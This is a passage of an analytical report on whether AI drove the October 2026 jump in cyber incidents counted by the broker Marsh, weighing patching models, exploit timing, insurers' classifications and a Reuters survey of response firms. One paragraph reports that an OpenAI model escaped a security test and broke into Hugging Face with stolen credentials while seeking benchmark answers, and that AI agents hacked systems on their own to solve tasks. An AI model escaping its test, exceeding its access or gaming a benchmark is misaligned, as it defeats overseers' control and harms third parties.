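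The model also covers only break-ins that begin with a software flaw, which Kutscher put at 32% of Mandiant's cases in 2025. If 32% of Marsh's incidents began that way and the number of those incidents rose 2.3-fold, the total would rise by about 42%, from 48 to 68. That increase would be near the bottom of the range for October, which was 1.4 to 1.9 times a normal fortnight. But Marsh's count may include lawsuits and system failures, which would make the share that starts with a software flaw smaller.

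One attack from the summer shows how soon attackers can now exploit software flaws. GreyNoise, a company that records attacks with a network of internet sensors, reconstructed a campaign against PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing. The program's maker published a security notice on 27 August 2026. On 31 August, an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, used AI to work on the flaws and broke into a first victim, in Australia, in just under four hours. The next day, AI agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the end of 2 September, the attacker had reached at least 395 organisations in 48 countries.

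In the model, 88% of systems would still be unpatched on day 4 if the mean time to patch were 30 days, and 97% would be if the median time were the Moody's figure. CISA, the US cyber security agency, now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days, according to VulnCheck. An organisation that did so would have patched PaperCut by 30 August, a day before the attack began.

### How fast are attackers in general?

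Published figures for time-to-exploit, the time between a flaw becoming known and attackers using it, vary so widely that they can seem contradictory. Kutscher gives a mean of minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attackers used a flaw, on average, a week before its patch came out. In 2018 the mean was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck reports a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation. The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, showed an average of under 20 hours in April, although Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) cautions that these data may be less relevant than they look.

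Much of the gap comes from which flaws each organisation counts, and from the difference between means and medians. In VulnCheck's data, attackers had already used 23% of the flaws by the day of publication, but almost 30% were more than a year old before anyone saw an attack, so no single average describes both groups well. When attackers use a flaw before a patch exists, defenders have no chance to patch it first, and AI can't increase exposure any further by speeding up the exploit. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the share of flaws exploited before public disclosure at 42% in 2025.

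VulnCheck's median time to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Given the Moody's patching time, 38% of systems would still have been unpatched at 120 days and 53% at 80, almost 1.4 times as many. Over the same period, the share of flaws that attackers used by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, so the speedup came from flaws that defenders already knew about, where faster patching could have helped.

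Security companies also measure how fast attackers move once they are inside. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) shows that Palo Alto's widely quoted figure of 72 minutes from entry to data theft applies only to the fastest quarter of the company's cases. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", how long criminals take to move from the first system they enter to another.

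| What the company measured | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to data theft (Palo Alto Networks) | 72 minutes | 285 minutes, a year before | Fastest 25% of intrusions |
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes | about 48 minutes in 2024 | Average |
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | 27 seconds | none given | Single fastest case |
| First entry to hand-off to a second criminal group (Kutscher) | 22 seconds | more than 8 hours in 2022 | Median |
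| Break-in to discovery (Kutscher) | 14 days | 11 days in 2024 | Median |

Not all of this speed comes from AI. Kutscher attributes the 22-second hand-off to cooperation between criminal groups, since the group that breaks in now often installs the second group's software during the initial attack. Kutscher also wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, since most still came from basic human and system failures.

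The table also describes attacks from before Marsh's May window, most of them in 2025, so it can't explain why October was busier than May. An intruder who moves quickly leaves defenders less time to stop an intrusion while it is still too small to report, but doesn't break into more companies as a result.

### Cheaper attacks and smaller targets

AI could also increase the number of attacks by making each one cheaper. An attack is worth attempting if the likely takings multiplied by the chance of success exceed the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in ten succeeds and each takes $5,000 of a skilled criminal's time. Only victims likely to yield more than $50,000 are worth attacking. If AI cuts the cost to $500, that threshold falls to $5,000. Small organisations far outnumber large ones, so even a modest fall in cost could add many targets.

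The PaperCut attacks are evidence that attacks are becoming less work to carry out. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* analyses a campaign against more than 500 systems and concludes that AI's strongest effect was to save human effort, with no new exploit technique involved. In GreyNoise's data, 204 of the 440 systems the attacker broke into belonged to the education sector. Schools are not obvious targets for a skilled criminal seeking a large ransom, though GreyNoise attributes the high number mainly to who buys PaperCut.

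GreyNoise saw the attacker go from breaking in to full control of the network at just 12 of the 395 organisations. AI had made break-ins so easy that, at least for a while, the attacker had more victims than they could deal with, and left some for days before returning. Further automation, or selling the access to other criminals, could remove that limit.

Insurers' records give weaker support to the idea that cheaper attacks are leading criminals to smaller targets. In Chubb's US data, claims have generally become more frequent since 2022 among both small and large companies, but their frequency has been more stable among mid-sized ones. If cheaper attacks were the main cause, the rise should be concentrated among small companies. Allianz did see attackers turning to smaller firms in 2025, according to IT-Online, but attributed this to large companies' better defences. Criminals may therefore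 have had a reason to choose smaller victims even without AI making attacks cheaper.

In September, Google's analysts called the price of the best models and of computing power one of the main barriers for attackers. Some criminals avoid paying by stealing access. Mandiant handled several cases in 2026 in which intruders ran AI models on a victim's account, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. Underground shops then resell the stolen access cheaply. Attackers can also download open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run, and the PaperCut attacker used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

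Howden Re (2026), a reinsurance broker, found that victims were less and less likely to pay ransoms in the first half of 2026. When fewer victims pay, each attack brings in less on average, and some attacks become unprofitable. A gang that wants to keep its income steady then has to attack more organisations, which AI makes easier.

Marsh's figures would show only part of any move towards smaller victims, because many small firms are not insured through Marsh. If cheap attacks on small organisations were the main change, incidents should rise more among all organisations than among Marsh's clients.

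### Does slower containment add to the count?

Schnur also blamed the longer time organisations take to contain attacks. Under Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of open cases equals the rate at which new cases arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays open. Slower containment would therefore increase the number of open cases even if new ones arrived at the same rate.

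Marsh's May figure of 48 incidents in a fortnight is 3.4 a day. If each stayed open for 25 days, the average length of a ransomware event in the Willis data, about 86 would be open at any time, and at 50 days each, about 171 would be. Clients would still report only 48 new incidents a fortnight, and Marsh says it counted new reports, so longer incidents would not explain its figure of 105. They might still make claims teams and the overstretched firms that respond to incidents feel that the number had doubled, because twice as many would be open at once.

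Slow containment can produce new reports if an intruder uses the extra time to reach another company. For this to raise the count from 48 to 105, 57 of the 105 incidents (54%) would need to have spread from another client, which seems far too many. In Palo Alto's investigations, attackers used software services run by outside companies in 23% of incidents. If 23% of Marsh's October incidents had spread from other clients and none had in May, the count would have risen from 48 to only 62.

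Delay can also push the cost of an incident past the retention. A company that might have paid for a small clean-up without telling anyone then has a reason to notify its insurer. Allianz says that a ransomware attack that reaches data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one the company catches early. This effect of delay could matter more than spread between companies, but there are no figures for how many incidents normally stay below the retention.

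In a September attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, AI agents carried out all the work after the break-in by themselves. The institute detected the attack after 19 minutes but took 19 hours to begin its response and another nine to contain the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026). Most of the delay came from people rather than the detection system.

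Quicker discovery could also raise the count, but only briefly. Suppose the time from break-in to discovery fell from 14 days to 7 over two weeks. Companies would discover three weeks' worth of break-ins in that time, so reports would rise by half even if attacks did not increase. This could have happened in October if attackers switched to the fast but conspicuous AI tools that Google describes. Nobody has published discovery times for that month.

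### Two more cautious views from the summer

*AI in cybersecurity* (June 2026), by Marsh's reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, describes AI as making existing tactics faster, more scalable and more accessible. According to the article, AI had not yet produced fundamentally new classes of attack or a new family of malware.

This is compatible with a large increase in incidents, because neither the patching model nor the cost example requires a new kind of attack. Schnur describes AI as an amplifier of risk, much as Guy Carpenter does. But the article is evidence against one possible explanation of a sudden jump, that AI had invented something existing defences couldn't recognise.

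Howden Re's findings make a large effect seem less likely. In the first half of 2026, AI appeared to be helping people find more software flaws, but the number that attackers were known to exploit did not rise comparably. VulnCheck similarly found that the number of newly published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited ones rose only 10%. Attackers used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck concluded that AI's impact had been "real but modest" and that the evidence did not justify the hype.

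But the number of incidents also depends on how many organisations attackers break into with each flaw. The PaperCut attacker used two flaws to break into 395 organisations. If AI lets attackers break into twice as many organisations with each flaw, incidents from exploited flaws will double even if the number of those flaws stays the same. Howden Re and VulnCheck did not report the number of victims per flaw, so their figures don't show whether this is happening.

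Both sets of figures also stop at the end of June. Google's data run to August and look different. Google's analysts recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about two-thirds higher. They suggested that most of the growth came from flaws that already had patches, and that attackers might be using AI to turn patches into exploits.

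Google also counted attacks on zero-days, which are flaws that had no patch yet. It found 22 in August, compared with a monthly average of 11 over the eight months. The other seven months averaged about nine, close to the 2025 monthly average of eight. One month could be a fluke, but the timing fits a change that began after Howden Re and VulnCheck stopped counting.

### What changed between June and October?

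AI models could already find and exploit flaws before the period in May that Marsh measured. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Mondaq lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and a Microsoft system among other tools that had found serious flaws by May. On 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as moving towards "industrial-scale" use of AI. Marsh's clients still reported only 48 incidents in the second half of that month. If AI caused the later rise, it was most likely because more criminals gained access to capable tools or learned to use them better.

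The spread of open-weight models would fit the timing of the rise. Moody's cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that these models were four to seven months behind the best ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten months. On that estimate, criminals would have been able to download something close to April's best models sometime between August and November, around Marsh's October window. The estimate is an average, though, and no one has shown that a particular model release led to more attacks.

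Documented criminal use of AI also increased over the period. On 8 September, Google's analysts said they had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous AI systems against real targets. By 16 November they had found the server that turned patches into attacks without human help. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for security testing, since at least August. Their targets included banks, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies. The Business Times reports that experts say freely available agentic tools have made hackers much more effective.

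This is reasonable evidence that attackers had better tools in October than in May. It is weaker evidence of how many more organisations they attacked. Of these cases, only the PaperCut campaign has a detailed count of victims, and it ended more than six weeks before Marsh's October window. It could have added to the October figure if, for example, the attacker sold the access to ransomware gangs, but GreyNoise did not know what the attacker planned to do with it.

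The PHP flaws fit the dates better. PHP released its patches on 21 October, early in the window. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the first reported attempts to exploit the flaws came 19 minutes after they became public. Amazon had detected an attempt four days before that. How many of these attempts succeeded against Marsh's clients is unknown.

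## How can anyone tell that AI was behind an incident?

Attackers had better tools in October than in May, which makes AI a plausible cause of the rise. But Schnur's claim was about particular incidents, and checking it would require evidence of how each one happened. The result would also depend on whether attributing an incident to AI means that attackers used AI at some point, that AI carried out a step the attack depended on, or that the incident would not have happened without AI.

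### Three meanings for one break-in

The attackers in the Ohio example got in through an unpatched server on 28 September and encrypted the manufacturer's systems three weeks later. If they used a chatbot to correct the spelling in the ransom note, AI was involved, but the attack would have gone the same way without it. If an AI agent studied the patch and wrote the exploit, AI carried out a step that the attack depended on.

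Even then, AI may not have been necessary. If the server was going to stay unpatched until Christmas, somebody would probably have broken in anyway. The company became a victim only because of AI if the manufacturer was going to patch the server on 5 October and no human would have finished an exploit before November.

Suppose, in the patching model, that AI produces an exploit on day 5 instead of day 30. If patching takes 30 days on average, about 57% of the systems still vulnerable on day 5 would have been patched by day 30, so attacks on them succeed only because AI produced the exploit sooner. With the much slower patching that Moody's measured, the share is 18%. At that rate, even if AI wrote the exploit for every one of these attacks, fewer than one in five would have needed AI to succeed.

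An attack can also depend on AI even if AI didn't carry out any decisive step. If AI saves a criminal a little work at every stage, a company that was not worth attacking may become worth attacking. An investigator would find nothing in that attack that a person couldn't have done without AI.

### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
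| Network and system logs | The victim and its forensic firm | What the intruders did, and how fast | Ordinary scripts are fast too |
| The attackers' tools or server | Investigators or police | Whether an AI model chose and carried out steps | Investigators seldom get hold of them |
| Account records, including requests to the model | The AI company | What the attackers asked for and received | They may not identify the victim |
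| The attackers' own messages | The gang, and sometimes police | Why they chose a target, and what they needed AI for | Criminals boast and lie |

Logs are the easiest evidence to get, but investigators often can't tell from them whether AI or a person did the work. *Cyber risk in the age of AI* (Cordonnier and Davis, Marsh Re, 2026) argues that AI mainly speeds up familiar tactics. If so, an exploit written by AI may leave the same traces on a server as one written by a person.

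Quick adaptation is a better clue than speed, since criminals were attacking thousands of systems at once with simple scripts long before they had AI. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* from Resilience, a cyber insurer, describes a ransomware operation called JADEPUFFER that corrected a failed step in 31 seconds. A simple script would normally have stopped or repeated the error.

AI companies have the most direct evidence that attackers used their models. According to the security blog jcmunera, the telecoms company Verizon worked with Anthropic to analyse 793 attackers who had used Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic had taken action against all of them for breaking its rules. The median attacker asked for help with about 15 of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, and a few asked for help with 40 or 50.

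However, these records are counts of users, and a user who asks for help may never break into anything. To connect an account to a break-in, someone has to match the AI company's records with the victim's logs, and normally no one has both. There are no account records to match if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, and if they used a stolen account, the records identify its owner, who is also a victim.

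None of this evidence directly shows what would have happened without AI. Messages between gang members might come close, for example if they showed that the gang had tried the same target without AI and given up. Otherwise researchers would have to estimate AI's effect across many attacks, as epidemiologists estimate how many cases of a disease are due to smoking without knowing which patients would have stayed healthy.

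### What a broker knows after two weeks

On 17 November, Reuters published Schnur's remarks from an interview that week. The October incidents were then between two and a half weeks and a month old. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), organisations took an average of 60 days to contain a breach after identifying it. At that pace, a client that discovered a breach on 18 October would contain it on 17 December. IBM leaves out very small breaches, so many of Marsh's clients may have contained theirs sooner, but a complete forensic report by mid-November would have been quick.

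Investigators were also hard to hire in October. Sygnia, an Israeli incident response firm, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June, its chief executive said in the Reuters article carried by The Business Times. Clients who did find a firm had legal reasons to keep its findings confidential, possibly even from their broker.

The forensic report may not mention AI. The victim needs to know how the intruders got in, what they took and whether they have gone. Unless the policy has different terms for AI attacks, the insurer pays the same whether a person or a model wrote the exploit, so neither the victim nor the insurer has much reason to pay to find out. Most insurers are not yet set up to track claims caused by AI, according to an Allianz Commercial report summarised in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026).

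Marsh's claims staff probably heard accounts from clients, lawyers and forensic firms in the first days after an incident. Those accounts can be good evidence that AI was involved in some cases, such as a fraud in which an employee heard a cloned voice. For a break-in through an unpatched server, they would more often be early guesses.

### What the counts allow

The May and October counts don't identify which incidents involved AI, but we can estimate AI's share of the October incidents by assuming that it caused the whole increase. October had 105 incidents, 57 more than May, so the share would be 54%. The Poisson interval for the ratio of the two counts (1.55 to 3.08) gives a range of 35% to 68%. If the baseline is instead the 2023 average of 69, the increase is 36 incidents and the share is 34%. With the inferred 2025 average of 55, the share is 48%.

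These percentages estimate how many incidents would not have happened without AI, and they are valid only if nothing else changed. The share of incidents that involved AI could be higher or lower. Attackers could have used it in far more than 54%, because criminals who wrote their phishing emails by hand in May may have switched to a chatbot by October without finding any more victims. Some of the 48 incidents in May probably involved AI too, since Google was already describing attackers' use of it as close to industrial in scale. But if a supplier's failure prompted the 57 extra reports, attackers might have used AI in very few of the 105.

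The percentages also don't limit the number of incidents that AI caused. If season, caution and client growth had raised the expected count to 82, the highest combination considered earlier, AI would account for only 23 of the 105 incidents, or 22%. But if better security could have cut the count from 48 in May to 40 in October had attackers not had AI, then AI would account for 65 incidents, or 62%.

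The only firm upper limit on the number of incidents in which attackers used AI is the number that had an attacker. In Resilience's portfolio, 16.7% of claims in the first half of 2026 were lawsuits over wrongful data collection, such as tracking visitors to a website. If Marsh counted such lawsuits as incidents and they made up the same share of its data, about 18 of the 105 incidents involved no attack, and attackers could have used AI in at most about 87.

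### How insurers and brokers classify AI

Willis's finding that AI was not yet a stand-alone driver of claims is consistent with almost any level of AI use. *Getting value from cyber insurance* (Willis, 2026) categorizes claims by events such as data breaches and ransomware, so an AI-assisted ransomware attack would count as ransomware. The data cover about $1 billion in insurer payments across more than 95 countries. But they can't show whether AI had become a major driver by October, because they end in January 2026 and nearly ten of their thirteen years came before ChatGPT.

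AI's part in the losses that Resilience reports could be anywhere from zero to 85%, depending on what counts as AI involvement. The insurer found no losses in its portfolio that it could attribute to AI in the first half of 2026, and none from attacks on AI models or the misuse of AI agents. It also found no claim that pointed to a fully automated attack, or to a flaw that a leading AI model had discovered. Yet 85.3% of its losses came from social engineering, which Resilience says AI has made more convincing. Social engineering's share of claims, 21.7%, is a better figure to compare with Marsh's data, because Marsh counts incidents and not money.

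Allianz Commercial, the German insurer's corporate business, published *Reported AI losses understate the true risk* (2026) on 19 November. It says that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data. It adds that AI's role is often hard to identify, and that insurers may record AI-related losses under cyber, product liability, crime, or directors' and officers' insurance (which covers managers when shareholders or others sue them).

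Most of what Allianz Commercial means by an AI loss has nothing to do with hackers. Its report uses four categories, which IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) lists:

- In a direct AI loss, an AI system does the harm itself, for example by giving wrong advice.
- An AI-related loss arises from wider business or legal problems in which AI is a material factor. Lawsuits against companies that exaggerated their AI abilities belong here.
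- An AI-accelerated loss is one where AI enables, scales or speeds up malicious activity, including cyber attacks and fraud.
- An AI-dependency loss starts with something else, but costs more because the company relies on AI and has no good fallback.

Only AI-accelerated losses match what Schnur described. Hinton gives the example of a large retailer that used AI on its supply chain platform to run its warehouses. When the platform failed, staff had to switch to paper and picked the wrong products. Allianz would record this as an AI-dependency loss, even though AI didn't cause the outage and an investigator looking for attackers' AI tools would find none.

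Allianz is probably right that its confirmed cases undercount the incidents that involved AI. Its *AI Risk* describes a grey area in which AI's involvement is difficult or impossible to prove, and Michael Daum, who heads Allianz's work on AI claims, says AI was highly likely to be involved in many cases. But if its involvement can't be proved, no one can say how large the grey area is. Insurers' records are therefore weak evidence against Schnur's claim, though they don't support it either.

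### From 16% to more than half

Two widely quoted estimates of attackers' AI use seem to differ by a factor of more than three. IBM's 2025 report estimated that attackers used AI in 16% of breaches. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* links AI to 55% of cybercrime cases. These percentages would give 17 and 58 incidents if applied to Marsh's October count.

IBM's figure comes from 600 organisations in 16 countries and regions that suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The study defined a breach as an event that potentially put confidential records at risk, and included only breaches involving 2,960 to 113,620 records. Researchers held 3,470 interviews with people who knew about the breaches, from chief executives to IT staff. Of the AI-driven attacks, 37% involved AI-written phishing or other messages, and 35% involved deepfakes.

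The 16% therefore depends on what those people knew or believed, and they are much more likely to notice a fake video than AI-written code. The true share could be well above 16%, though some interviewees may have blamed AI for a phishing email that a person wrote. IBM also warns that its sample was not scientific and that margins of error can't be applied to it.

A year later, IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reported a 56% rise, from 16% to 25%, based on 602 organisations with breaches up to February 2026. But the 2025 figure was a share of breaches, while the new one is a share of malicious breaches, which exclude accidents. If 60% of breaches were malicious, for example, a quarter of those would be 15% of all breaches, and there would have been no rise. IBM may have used the same base both times and only changed the wording. Its British announcement, *More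 Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), uses a third description, saying that more than one in four organisations reported "AI-generated attacks".

INTERPOL's 55% is probably a share of countries, not of cases. It comes from a survey that 36 African countries completed in 2025. The answers about AI in cybercrime cases ranged from "never" to "frequently", and INTERPOL added the 47% for "occasionally" to the 8% for "frequently". Those percentages match 17 and 3 countries out of 36. Other survey results also fit this reading, such as the 83% of countries with a dedicated cybercrime law, which would be 30 of 36. If it is right, 20 countries said they saw AI at least occasionally, and a country could truthfully have said that if AI appeared in one case in 20.

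INTERPOL's cases also include online scams and sextortion (blackmail with intimate images), most of which would never reach a corporate insurer. The respondents had limited means of detecting AI, since only 22% of digital forensic units had working knowledge of AI-driven threats. In the opening of its August announcement, INTERPOL (2026) describes AI as "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes" without mentioning any of these limits.

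The press similarly changed a finding from Verizon's annual breach report. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, whether a person or AI found it. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen credentials. Verizon did warn that AI was speeding up such attacks, but its 31% figure doesn't measure the use of AI.

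### Cases where someone did establish it

The clearest cases are ones where an AI company's own model did the hacking. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Resilience, the model was looking for the answers to a benchmark and took more than 17,000 actions using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. According to *Folgeschäden des Fortschritts*, a report by the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung, Anthropic acknowledged in August that AI agents had carried out hacking attacks by themselves to solve problems their developers had set.

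The Hugging Face break-in can be attributed to AI in all three senses. AI carried out the attack, and without the AI there would have been no attacker. But the evidence was unusually good because OpenAI was running the test and knew which model it was testing, whereas criminals don't publish their records.

Investigators have also established AI's role in attacks by criminals. According to Resilience, the security company Sysdig documented JADEPUFFER running from the first search for weaknesses to the destruction of data with no human operator. Google's analysts found a server on which AI agents turned patches into exploits. Both cases are strong evidence that AI carried out decisive steps, but they don't show that the victims would have been safe without it, because skilled criminals can do the same work more slowly.

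Deepfake fraud is easier for a victim to recognise. The finance chief of a small financial firm insured by Resilience joined an audio-only Microsoft Teams meeting and heard what sounded like the chief executive and a well-known lawyer discussing an urgent acquisition. The supposed chief executive then told the finance chief to wire the money. Neither the real chief executive nor the lawyer had taken part, which the firm could confirm by asking them. Resilience concluded that the attackers had trained voice-cloning models on public recordings, and it recovered the full amount. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million in 2024 when a deepfake video call tricked an employee in Hong Kong, according to Hinton.

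In both frauds, the fake voice or video was the decisive step. But the victims might have lost the money even without AI, since criminals have long impersonated executives by email.

### How strong is "a significant number"?

In the Reuters interview, Schnur drew the conclusion about the 105 incidents from signs that attackers in general were using AI tools to find vulnerabilities. The remark about "a significant number" came straight after one about those signs and began with "So". Schnur may also have known details of individual cases, but mentioned none.

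If the claim is that attackers used AI somewhere in many of the incidents, it is quite likely true. Applying IBM's figure of one in four malicious breaches to the 105 incidents gives about 26, if all 105 were malicious. That figure covers a period that ended eight months before October, and criminals' tools improved a good deal in those eight months. Marsh's claims staff also hear about more incidents than almost anyone, so Schnur's impression deserves some weight even without a published count.

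The evidence that AI carried out a decisive step in a significant number of the incidents is weaker. Schnur was talking about attackers finding vulnerabilities, where AI is much harder to recognise than in a deepfake call. Few forensic reports could have been ready. Some clients' investigators may have found an AI tool by mid-November, but it is hard to see how Marsh could have known this for dozens of cases.

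Schnur offered only the general trend and the rise itself as evidence that a significant number of incidents would not have happened without AI, and the rise has other possible causes. Reuters' opening statement that AI is leading to more incidents also depends on this claim.

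## Do other counts show the same rise?

Most other counts that cover October 2026 also rose, though generally by less than Marsh's. Insurers' figures and polls of the public stop before October and show anything from no change to a moderate rise. Other companies' counts can help to show whether incidents increased or only Marsh's records changed. Marsh may have gained clients, changed what it calls an incident or picked two unusual fortnights, but none of that would affect the workload of an incident response firm in Israel or the claims of an unconnected insurer.

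### The Reuters survey

On 30 November, Reuters published a survey of 16 cyber response, technology and insurance firms, drawing on data and interviews from the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan. Most reported large increases in October, and many put them between 30% and 100%, according to The Business Times. Thirteen companies have figures in the article:

| Company | What it counted | Compared with | Change in October 2026 |
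|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Not given | 5 times as many |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | October 2025 | 3 times as many |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Not given | 3 times as many |
| Cisco | Incidents | Its 2026 average | More than double |
| Kroll | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 72% |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or a comparable period | Up about two-thirds each |
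| LevelBlue | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 41% |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 27% |
| Sophos | Incidents | October 2025 | Flat |
| Huntress | Incidents | October 2025 | Flat |

Four more companies described an increase without giving figures. SentinelOne said it had worked on more incidents in October than at any time in its history. Palo Alto Networks reported a surge in attacks and a shortage of capacity across the industry. A Microsoft vice-president said incidents were rising "across the board". The chief cybersecurity strategist at NTT, the Japanese telecoms company, said attacks in Japan had been "skyrocketing".

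The median of the 13 figures is a rise of about two-thirds, but they don't all measure the same thing. GuidePoint and Wiz counted requests for help, which companies can make when they only suspect a breach. Seven companies gave a count of incidents or attacks and clearly compared it with October 2025: Sygnia, Kroll, LevelBlue, Rapid7, Booz Allen Hamilton, Sophos and Huntress. The median rise among those seven is 41%, which is Rapid7's figure.

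Reuters did not explain how it chose the 16 firms. It says some were insurers but names none, so Marsh could be one of them. The companies in the table sell security products or services, so they benefit from news of a surge in attacks, as Marsh does. Sophos and Huntress reported flat counts despite that incentive, which makes their figures more credible.

### October against October

Comparing one October with the next removes the effect of the season. Suppose a firm normally has 100 incidents in May and 133 in October, about the seasonal difference that Allianz's half-year figures suggested. If attackers are no more active than usual, the firm's incidents will still rise 33% from May to October, but they won't be higher than in the previous October. Marsh compared May with October, so its 119% rise includes any seasonal increase.

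Cisco's comparison of October with its 2026 average also doesn't adjust for seasonal variation. It may understate the change, because the average may include October itself. If October was exactly twice the average for January to October, it was 2.25 times the average of the other nine months.

Marsh has not published its count for late October 2025, but it can be roughly estimated. Marsh's US and Canadian clients reported an estimated 1,420 claims in 2025. If those claims were split between the two halves of the year as Allianz's were, an average fortnight in the second half would have had about 62. The October 2026 count of 105 is 68% higher, with a range of roughly 40% to 100% from chance variation in the 105 alone. On this estimate, Marsh's rise is about the same as those at Kroll, LevelBlue, Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam.

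But year-on-year figures don't show when in the year the rise happened. Rapid7's vice-president Christiaan Beek described "a year-long climb in volume". At a steady growth rate of 41% a year, incidents would rise only 15% in the five months between Marsh's two windows, from 48 to 55. At two-thirds a year, they would reach only 59. If the other companies' increases were as gradual as Rapid7's, most of Marsh's jump must have come from something else, such as the season, a quiet May or a burst of incidents in late October.

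A burst late in October would fit the monthly figures fairly well. The response firms counted the whole month, while Marsh counted only the last two weeks. If incidents ran at their normal rate until 17 October and then at 2.19 times that rate until the end of the month, the October total would be 54% above normal, close to LevelBlue's 60%. But a rate 54% above normal every day would give the same total, so weekly figures would be needed to distinguish the two.

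Customer growth is also a bigger problem over twelve months than over five. At the insurer Resilience, claims roughly doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but claims per 100 policies rose only 36%, from 33.7 to 45.9, so the number of policies must have grown by nearly half. If a response firm's customer base grew that fast, its incidents would rise by almost 50% even if each customer's risk stayed the same. None of the October figures in the Reuters survey comes with a number of customers, so some of the growth in the table may come from firms gaining customers. Similarly, a flat count at a growing company would mean fewer incidents per customer.

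### More incidents, but not always worse ones

Rapid7's count rose by 41%, but the number of severe incidents it handled stayed level. Beek was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders, and said the increase was in lower-level intrusions. If Rapid7 had counted 100 incidents in October 2025, for example, and 20 were severe, it would have counted 141 a year later, still with 20 severe ones. Lower-level incidents would have risen by about half, from 80 to 121, and the severe share would have fallen from 20% to 14%.

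AI could produce this pattern if it lets criminals attempt many more break-ins but helps them less once they are inside, because minor intrusions would then rise faster than serious ones. The PaperCut campaign fits this pattern, since the attacker broke into hundreds of organisations but took full control of only a few networks. Better detection would also produce it, because companies that catch intruders early can keep minor incidents from becoming severe.

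Sophos's incident count was flat, but its billable hours rose by 23%, so the average incident took 23% more work. That fits Schnur's remark about slower containment, which can increase a firm's workload even when the number of victims it helps doesn't rise.

Rapid7 and Sophos seem to have seen different changes in October, with a rise in minor cases at one and in work per case at the other. Neither saw a jump in the number of serious attacks. Marsh's figures don't include severity, so its clients could have seen either change, or something worse.

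### When response firms are full

Sygnia's teams were already overworked when an Asian client reported a breach on 29 October. On the same day, an American company facing a ransom demand, a cryptocurrency company and several European companies also asked for help, and Sygnia turned them all away.

A victim that one firm turns away will usually try another, and each firm may record the call. If every firm turns away a share *q* of callers and victims keep calling until one accepts them, each victim makes 1/(1 − *q*) calls on average. If that share rose from 10% to 50%, the average would rise from about 1.1 calls to 2, so requests for help would rise by 80% even if the number of victims stayed the same.

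This makes the threefold rise at Wiz hard to interpret. Repeated calls could explain a good part of it, but to explain all of it, firms would have had to go from turning away one caller in ten to seven in ten, which seems too many even for that October. Repeated calls are less likely to explain GuidePoint's fivefold rise, since its calls came from regular customers, who would presumably try GuidePoint first. But these customers may also call about things that turn out to be harmless, especially in a month of alarming news.

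Counts of incidents that a firm handled can instead understate a rise. A firm with enough staff for 50 incidents a month might have handled 40 in October 2025. If demand then doubled to 80, the firm would handle 50, turn 30 away and report a rise of 25%. A firm that was at capacity in both years would report no rise. This could in principle explain the flat counts at Sophos and Huntress, but Reuters does not report that either turned anyone away.

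Marsh's count is better in this respect because a client reports an incident to its broker once, however many response firms it calls, and a broker has no reason to refuse the notice. But the shortage may have raised Marsh's count indirectly. Insurers keep panels of approved response firms, so a company whose usual firm was full had a new reason to contact its insurer, perhaps about an incident it would otherwise not have reported. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

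An anecdote also suggests that criminals were short of capacity. According to The Business Times, Sygnia's chief executive Guy Segal said that the American company eventually agreed to pay the ransom, and the gang replied that it was too busy and would come back later. If the story is typical, the increase did not come only from nervous customers calling more often, because a gang gets busy only when it has more victims. But this is one case, and it comes from a firm that had just turned the victim away.

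### What happened in October

People in the security industry have started calling the month "Black October", after a series of prominent breaches that they attributed to AI tools. Two of the events Reuters names happened within Marsh's October window, from the 18th to the 31st. On the 21st, European governments took websites offline because of the PHP flaws. On the 29th, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

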